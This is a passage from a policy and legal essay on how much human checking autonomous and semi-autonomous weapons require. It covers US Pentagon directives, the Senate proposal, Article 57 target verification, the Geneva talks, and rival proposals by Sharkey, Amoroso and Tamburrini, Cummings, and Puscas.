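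Officials are supposed to document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, so an inspector inside the Pentagon could check, but outsiders can learn very little. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through senior review, according to a congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The lack of known reviews could mean that no weapon needed one, that officials categorized weapons so as to avoid one, or that the reviews were secret.

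### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an updated directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September, and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule.

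President Trump did not specify what the new text should require of displays or operators, but the text has to fit a broader policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping AI systems "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A weapon might meet that definition even if its operator could stop it only after its first wrong attack.

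Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the update would prevent friendly fire, including incidents involving semi-autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets. He also doubted that 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks to American troops.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have issued one without releasing it, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex. The 2023 directive is still the latest text that people outside the government can check a weapon against.

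### The Senate committee's proposal

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would specify more clearly what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons, but the bill would require the weapons to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or end an attack, and include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The weapons would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

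An inspector could test the crew's power to intervene by simulating attacks on the wrong objects and counting how many the crew stopped in time. A stop button would score badly if the crew could see that the target was wrong only after firing a missile they could not recall. "Adequate" is as vague a standard for monitoring data as "appropriate" is for judgement, but the same trial would give some idea of whether the data were good enough.

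The rule on records is the easiest to inspect, and the records could help investigators after an accident. The Vincennes tapes did not preserve what the captain and his two senior officers had selected on their consoles. A useful log would therefore cover what each person saw and when, and how the software chose the target.

The committee also proposed a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The record could show how often crews catch errors, which studies of famous accidents cannot. It would still omit errors that nobody noticed, such as a wrong target that everyone believed was right.

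The Pentagon's operational testing office would help enforce the bill, although this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In its July/August issue, the Arms Control Association called the new rules' path through Congress uncertain.

### Everything feasible to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the duty is also part of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

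States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including the military situation. The duty to verify targets can therefore require a day of checking before an attack on a parked truck, but only a glance at a radar display when an incoming missile is seconds away. A crew can do everything feasible and still be wrong about whether the target is lawful.

An inspector could use a log to find out what evidence a reviewer opened, how old it was and what else was available. Whether the reviewer should have looked at more is a legal judgement that cannot be made from a log alone. That judgement is easier in some cases than in others. For example, the murals at the school in Minab had been visible on Google Earth for years, so it would be hard to argue that checking a recent picture of the building was not feasible.

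### Sari's argument about when verification ends

The law requires an operator who has chosen a particular object to verify it before launching the weapon. Sari asks what happens when people choose only a category of object and leave the weapon to find one.

Armed forces select targets in stages. A weapon searching an area does only some of this work, usually by matching an object to a profile that people wrote, so the selection depends on both the people and the weapon.

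Sari then divides the duty of verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and establishing which particular person or object is the target (individuation). The next table applies these elements to two of the drone attacks described earlier.

| Element | A pilot locks on to a truck | A crew sends a Harpy to search for radars |
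|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The pilot watches the truck on video | Planners study enemy radars; the weapon later detects a signal |
| Assessing reliability | The pilot judges the picture and any reports | Planners judge the intelligence, but nobody judges the particular signal |
| Deciding lawfulness | The pilot decides about this truck | Planners decide in advance about types of radar |
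| Individuation | The pilot marks the truck | The weapon matches one signal after launch |

The duty applies to the actual person or object under attack, such as a particular truck, rather than to a category such as "enemy trucks". When the crew launches an area search, nobody knows yet which truck will be attacked. Sari therefore concludes that people cannot fully discharge the duty when they activate the weapon, and that it continues until someone or something has identified the actual target.

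The argument also affects proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. That rule applies only once the target is a military objective, so the target has to be verified first. If verification is incomplete at launch, the proportionality assessment is too. A commander can estimate how many civilians are usually in the area, but not how many will be beside a truck that the drone hasn't found yet.

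Article 57 requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods as well as in verifying targets, so a crew should not be able to escape the duty to verify by picking a weapon that makes verification impossible. One objection is that the duty binds people, and it seems pointless to say it continues after launch if they have no way to do anything more. But the crew knew before launch that nobody would be able to finish the check, and they may have been able to choose a drone with a camera and a working link, or to search a smaller area.

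It is less clear how long the work done before launch stays valid. Sari cites a 2021 SIPRI study that treated this as an open question. An inspector could at least compare the time of the last human check with the time of the strike. A two-hour gap might be harmless for a radar in the desert, but ten minutes could be too long on a busy road.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a stricter view of what people must do themselves. According to Sari, it holds that operators should fully meet the duty of verification before they launch an autonomous weapon, and may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. In August the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding treaty should include.

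Sari and the Red Cross disagree about timing, but an army could accept both Sari's view that the duty concerns the particular object and the Red Cross's view that a machine may not make the legal assessment. It could then use area search in very few cases. A person would have to look at the object before the strike, or the army would have to search only where everything the weapon could match was certain to be a lawful target. A search for a few known enemy radars in open country might qualify, but a search for trucks on a public road would not.

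The strength of the Red Cross's objection depends largely on whether matching an object to a profile counts as a legal assessment. Enemy missiles and military radars are military by nature, so planners can make the legal judgement in advance, and the machine only has to identify the object. But a civilian truck becomes a lawful target only because of how someone is using it, and a soldier who fits the profile may be wounded or surrendering by the time a drone arrives. The objection is much stronger in those cases because a correct match does not establish that an attack is lawful.

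To check compliance with the Red Cross rule, an inspector can look in the log for the name of the person who made the legal assessment, but a name does not prove that the person assessed anything. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets would have left a name beside every approval. The inspector would also need to see what evidence the person had and whether it concerned the object that the weapon hit.

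### What governments agreed in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has been revising a draft known as the rolling text. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

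The June 2026 version, which Sari quotes, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without the operator intervening. Sari thinks the delegates have focused too much on how these verbs relate to each other. People always help identify and select targets, if only by writing the target profile, so a government could argue that almost no weapon does all three alone. He would focus on how the operator and the system divide the work.

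An inspector could partly test whether a weapon fits the June description by switching it on at a range and leaving the controls alone. If it attacked something, it would seem to fit. But the draft excludes weapons whose users have already chosen the specific target or group, so the inspector would also need a record of that choice.

In a United Nations transcript (2026), a speaker congratulates the group's chair on reaching consensus on a set of elements for an instrument. That consensus did not settle whether the instrument would be a treaty.

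JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the member states, at their review conference that ended on 21 November, gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. They put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting was complete. Opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

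The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

The Swiss president of the conference defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", given the need for consensus. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control". Russia is right that Article 57 already applies to these weapons, but Sari and the Red Cross disagree on when an operator has satisfied it.

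## Proposals for how much human checking each use needs

Governments can promise "human control" without agreeing on what it involves. ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* points out that the phrase could mean pressing a button to start an attack, or only programming a weapon for its mission.

Four proposals are more specific. Noel Sharkey ranks levels of operator involvement in an attack. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini would require close control unless states agree on an exception. Mary Cummings would have people certify targets and weapons beforehand. Ioana Puscas focuses on displays and training.

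Two systems show how the proposals differ. One is a ship's gun like Phalanx, firing in automatic mode on the open sea at missiles seconds from impact. The other is a drone that searches a town for military vehicles and can either attack by itself or send pictures to an operator first.

### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey (2018) bases *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* on a psychological distinction between the fast, automatic thinking people use for tennis or cycling and the slower deliberation they use for difficult decisions. When people think automatically, they suppress doubt, invent intentions and ignore missing evidence. They may mistake farm workers loading muckrakes onto a truck for people loading rifles, or assume a man firing a rifle is hostile because they haven't looked around and seen the wolf hunting his goats. Deliberation can catch such mistakes, but stress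 and time pressure easily disrupt it.

Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control when he wrote the guidelines, therefore grades control by how much deliberation it allows.

| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that software provides | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
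| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that software has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto an attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Takes no part in selecting the target or starting the attack | Unacceptable |

Level 3 is approval mode, level 4 is veto mode and level 5 is automatic mode. Sharkey rejects approval mode because of automation bias, citing an experiment by Cummings in which operators supervising Tomahawk missiles did worse when the computer's recommendation was wrong. He thinks veto mode also undermines the legal presumption that protects civilians, since the attack goes ahead unless someone finds a reason to stop it. Even a list of targets can be a problem if the software ranks it, because a busy operator may just take the top one.

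He gives the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as an example of what a short veto time does. The example fits only partly, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and chose to fire.

Whatever the level, Sharkey wants the operator to:

- know the target area and its context fully when starting a specific attack;
- be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning;
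- take an active mental part in the attack;
- have time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and whom the attack might harm;
- be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

The ship's gun fails this test because it is at level 5 in automatic mode, and adding an approval button would only move it to level 3. The guidelines make no exception for incoming missiles, although the crew has very little to deliberate about when a missile is about to hit the ship. Giving up the gun on the open sea would endanger the crew and protect almost nobody.

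Sharkey's scheme suits the drone much better. It would require the operator to find the target personally or choose among several, with time to think. It rules out letting the drone attack on its own or showing the operator a single truck to approve or reject.

However, the levels don't measure workload. Suppose each drone finds 30 possible targets an hour. An operator with one drone has two minutes for each target, while an operator with four drones has 30 seconds, yet both are at level 2. A designer could even turn a level 3 system into a level 2 system by showing the operator three trucks at once, which might leave less time for each.

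Sharkey would reply that the operator must also have enough time, so the one with four drones may fail anyway. That is a good answer, but it makes the judgment depend mostly on the list of conditions, and Sharkey does not say how much time is enough. Trials with planted errors, run at different paces, could provide a figure.

In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) similarly objects that the phrase "human in the loop" covers anyone who is present, even someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on. One of his examples is C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A former operator said that the person "just presses the button" that authorises the gun to track and destroy its targets.

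DiNapoli also thinks it is unrealistic to require that a person be able to intervene in every attack, since states already use weapons that do not allow it. He would generally call control meaningful if a person can understand and shape the system's outcomes. Control of the gun could pass that test because people choose its settings and decide whether to switch it on. But the test is so broad that the commander of an hour-long drone search might claim to pass it too.

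### High control unless states agree otherwise

Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, keep Sharkey's levels with small changes but reject the idea that one rule suits every weapon. Their 2021 article, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, gives the human three jobs. A person should stop a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, be answerable if an attack breaks the law, and ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions.

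Their default is level 1 or 2 for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, each stating what the weapon does, where and how it works, and which lower level is then enough. They suggest three:

- a person may only supervise and override (level 4) if the weapon does nothing except defend against objects;
- a person may approve the software's choice (level 3) if planners selected the target in advance, because the operator then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed;
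- level 3 may also be enough for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas.

The exception for planned targets looks too generous after the strike on the school in Minab. Planners had selected that target in advance, and the step that failed was confirming that nothing had changed.

Amoroso and Tamburrini treat searching, learning and swarming as reasons for closer control, because these abilities make a weapon less predictable. They exclude level 5 unless the limits on area and time are so tight that people have in effect chosen the targets. Several missiles fired at one particular line of tanks would qualify for this exception, even if the missiles divided the tanks among themselves.

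The British Brimstone missile would not qualify when it searches for targets inside a box that an operator has drawn. An early version could work only that way, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force wanted a person to choose the target there, so in 2007 it asked for a modification that would let crews select it with a laser instead.

On the open sea, the ship's gun would fit the exception for defence against objects, provided that someone supervised it and could override it. Amoroso and Tamburrini are more candid about the supervisor's possible limits in an earlier version of the proposal, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019). They admit in a footnote that sudden or massed attacks may require a response faster than people can follow, and suggest using colours to show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile.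 The colours might help a crew notice a returning aircraft while it is still a minute away. In the last few seconds, though, the gun would effectively operate at level 5, even if it were officially classed as level 4.

The drone would not qualify for an exception, because it searches for targets, attacks ones that nobody has identified in advance, and flies over civilians. The operator would therefore have to choose each vehicle it attacks.

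Exceptions to human checking could spread too far. A Defense One article (2025) on defending against drone swarms cited Phalanx as evidence that taking people out of the decision is nothing new. A navy could extend the same reasoning from missiles to drones, then to uncrewed boats and finally to crewed speedboats, each time arguing that the gun only defends the ship.

Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that their default makes this harder, because a state would have to notify other states of each exception, write it out as a rule and justify it. Any use states had not agreed on would stay forbidden. They contrast this with the Red Cross's 2021 proposal, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and permit the rest under strict limits. The 2019 version also suggests that states might have to keep records of each engagement and hand them to a treaty body if there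 were good grounds for suspicion.

This reply is convincing in theory, but it needs a binding treaty, which the United States and Russia oppose. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that American policy already varies its requirements by type of use, as they recommend. They add that senior officials can override the policy, so a weapon that fails review one year could pass the next.

### Certifying targets and weapons beforehand

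Sharkey relies on Cummings's experiment, but Cummings draws almost the opposite conclusion from such research. A robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, she argues in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that giving people the last word is not meaningful control if they make so many mistakes under pressure. She prefers "meaningful human certification", and uses two engagements to explain why.

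In April 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on an American radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the F-15s, did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the deaths.

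In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review did not catch the mistake.

Cummings treats the helicopters as a case of high uncertainty, because the targets were moving and nobody had selected them in advance. The warehouse should have been a case of low uncertainty, because it was a fixed building and planners had time to study it. The pilot in such an attack is mostly busy reaching the release point and watching for missiles, with little attention left for judging the target. In her view, the most meaningful control comes earlier, when someone approves the target.

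She therefore proposes certification in two layers. First, people certify that a target is lawful and specify under what conditions. Second, tests must show that the weapon can identify and attack that target better than people would in similar circumstances, while responding to changes and obeying the rules of engagement. She thinks Tomahawk missiles already meet this standard against well-mapped buildings.

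The embassy is an awkward example for her argument, because the bomb went where people had sent it and a perfectly certified weapon would have done the same. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab had the accuracy she praises, but American records of the building's use were years out of date, and knowing exactly where a building is does not establish what it is used for.

Cummings accepts that people make mistakes when choosing targets, and she wants strict standards for this layer too. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) gives her some support. Ekelhof argues, based on interviews and conversations with more than 50 military practitioners, that people exercise control throughout the targeting process and that intelligence staff do roughly 85–90% of the work. Certifying a target would therefore have to include the intelligence staff's evidence as well as the commander's signature.

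The ship's gun could do well under this proposal because it is clearly faster than a person, who takes about half a second to see a problem and act even when fully attentive. Tests would also have to show that the gun does not fire on friendly aircraft, and a commander would still decide when and where to switch it on.

The drone would have failed a target-recognition test in 2019. Cummings cites an experiment in which image-recognition software misidentified a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in unusual positions, such as lying on their side. Computer vision has improved since then, and she thinks armies would be obliged to use a weapon that proved significantly better than people at finding such targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still require a person to choose each vehicle, because doing well on tests would not make the drone a moral agent.

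But tests may not resemble combat, and Cummings concedes that engineers do not know how to predict when software like this will misidentify something. Ruling out even simple errors takes a lot of testing. If a system gets through *n* independent trials without a mistake, its true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. Showing that a drone misidentifies fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 would take about 3,000 different vehicles without an error, and they would have to resemble the traffic in the town. Showing that the Patriot crews and software of 2003 had the error rate calculated earlier, one in 450,000 sorties, would take about 1.35 million sorties without a mistake.

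Cummings can reply that the same doubt applies to people. Nobody tests crews in real combat either, and requiring live approval means assuming that the approver will catch mistakes. A certificate could also be narrow, covering the gun at sea but not in a harbour.

Testing helps only if someone acts on the results, and the Army knew before 2003 that its Patriot missile system sometimes misclassified aircraft. Cummings proposes ending American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents, which would at least give them a reason to take bad test results seriously.

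### What better displays can and cannot do

Puscas does not assign a level of control to each weapon. Her study asks what an operator needs for any level to work. The operator should be able to see what the system is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it. From interviews and earlier research, Puscas collects more specific advice:

- involve operators throughout the design, and keep revising it as they try it out;
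- show which mode the system is in and when it is reaching the limits of what it can handle;
- help the operator take over when the mode changes;
- have the software say when it does not know something or needs input;
- update the training as the software changes.

Puscas also warns that a simple-looking screen can hide a system's complexity without reducing it. DiNapoli describes an accident that shows the danger of confusion about modes. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain was using touch-screen controls in a backup mode that let one steering station take control from another. Steering moved to a different station by mistake, the confused crew lost control, and the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker, killing ten sailors in the collision. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design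 had made the crew's errors more likely.

Explanations add to an operator's work and can persuade the operator to accept an answer that needs more checking. A screen might give an 87% probability that a truck is a lawful target. Puscas asks whether that is enough to attack, what the other 13% means, and whether the screen should say "13% uncertainty" instead. She also reports a concern that a perfectly transparent system could leave the operator with all the blame for an error, since nobody can hold the software accountable.

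She formally recommends that delegates to the UN's expert group discuss interfaces and training in detail, state more clearly what human control should achieve so that engineers can design for it, and consider what it means to treat AI as part of a team. These requests are sensible, but a navy could not use them to decide whether it may switch on the gun.

They do suggest what the gun's crew should see. Before an attack, the display could show the mode, the area the gun covers and any nearby aircraft that it might treat as a target. During the attack there is no time for an explanation. In the earlier example, approval took five of the gun's roughly seven seconds. A display that halved the approval time would leave about four seconds for the gun, which is still very little time.

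So an interface can help people use the time they have, but it can't give them more. The gun's crew can check for friendly aircraft minutes before a missile appears. The drone's operator often has minutes per vehicle, which a good design could make more useful. Studies of reconnaissance drones found that operators wanted to "fly the camera" and leave the aircraft's movements to the software. With that control, an operator could look at a truck from the other side before deciding.

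### Is "defensive" the right dividing line?

A rule could require less human checking for defensive weapons, such as the ship's gun, than for offensive ones, such as the drone. A defender does not choose when the attack comes and may die by waiting. An object's fast approach towards a ship is also some evidence that it is a threat, and a parked truck's behaviour offers no such evidence. The rule would be easy to explain, and navies that rely on Phalanx could accept it.

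However, the crews of USS Vincennes, USS Gettysburg, the Patriot batteries and the Tor-M1 near Tehran were all acting defensively, or believed they were. Additional Protocol I also counts defensive violence as an attack, so the duty to verify a target still applies. The gun was acceptable on the open sea because of a combination of features other than its defensive role, which defensive weapons often lack.

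| Use | Defensive | Aimed only at objects without people | Few bystanders | Stays with what it protects | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles, open sea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seconds |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Yes | No | No, airliners | Yes | Under four minutes |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Yes | Intended to be | No, friendly aircraft | Yes | About a minute |
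| Turret in Hebron | Yes, according to the army | No | No | Yes | Varies |
| Harpy searching open country for radars | No | No, radars can have crews | Yes | No | Hours before launch |
| Drone searching a town | No | No | No | No | Often minutes |

Short warning is a reason to give up live approval, but it doesn't make a mistake less likely. The Tor-M1 operator reportedly had about ten seconds to decide, which made the airliner harder to recognise. An uncrewed target and a lack of bystanders limit the harm from a mistake. A fixed position helps because the crew can learn what normally passes by, although a long-range missile can still reach aircraft that the crew knows little about.

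Amoroso and Tamburrini seem to have moved in this direction. In 2019 they allowed supervision alone for weapons with "exclusively defensive functions". By 2021 the weapon also had to be "anti-materiel", and their sample rule added that it must operate in a sufficiently structured setting. Those additions make the word "defensive" much less important. It still prevents a navy from sending the weapon out to search for targets, but a limit on where the weapon may fire could do that more precisely.

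A rule could instead allow automatic fire only when there is no time for approval, the target profile covers only uncrewed objects, and the crew has recently checked for aircraft and boats nearby. This would let the gun fire automatically on the open sea, but not at crewed speedboats, however urgently the ship needed to stop them. A fishing boat can look much like a speedboat, so a person should decide whether to fire.

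The hardest case is a ship in a busy harbour with a missile seconds away. There may be no time for a person to approve firing the ship's automatic gun, but its rounds could hit people on shore or in other boats. Even though the gun is defensive, the captain would have to decide whether to switch it on by weighing the danger to the crew against the danger to everyone else in the harbour, preferably before the missile appeared.
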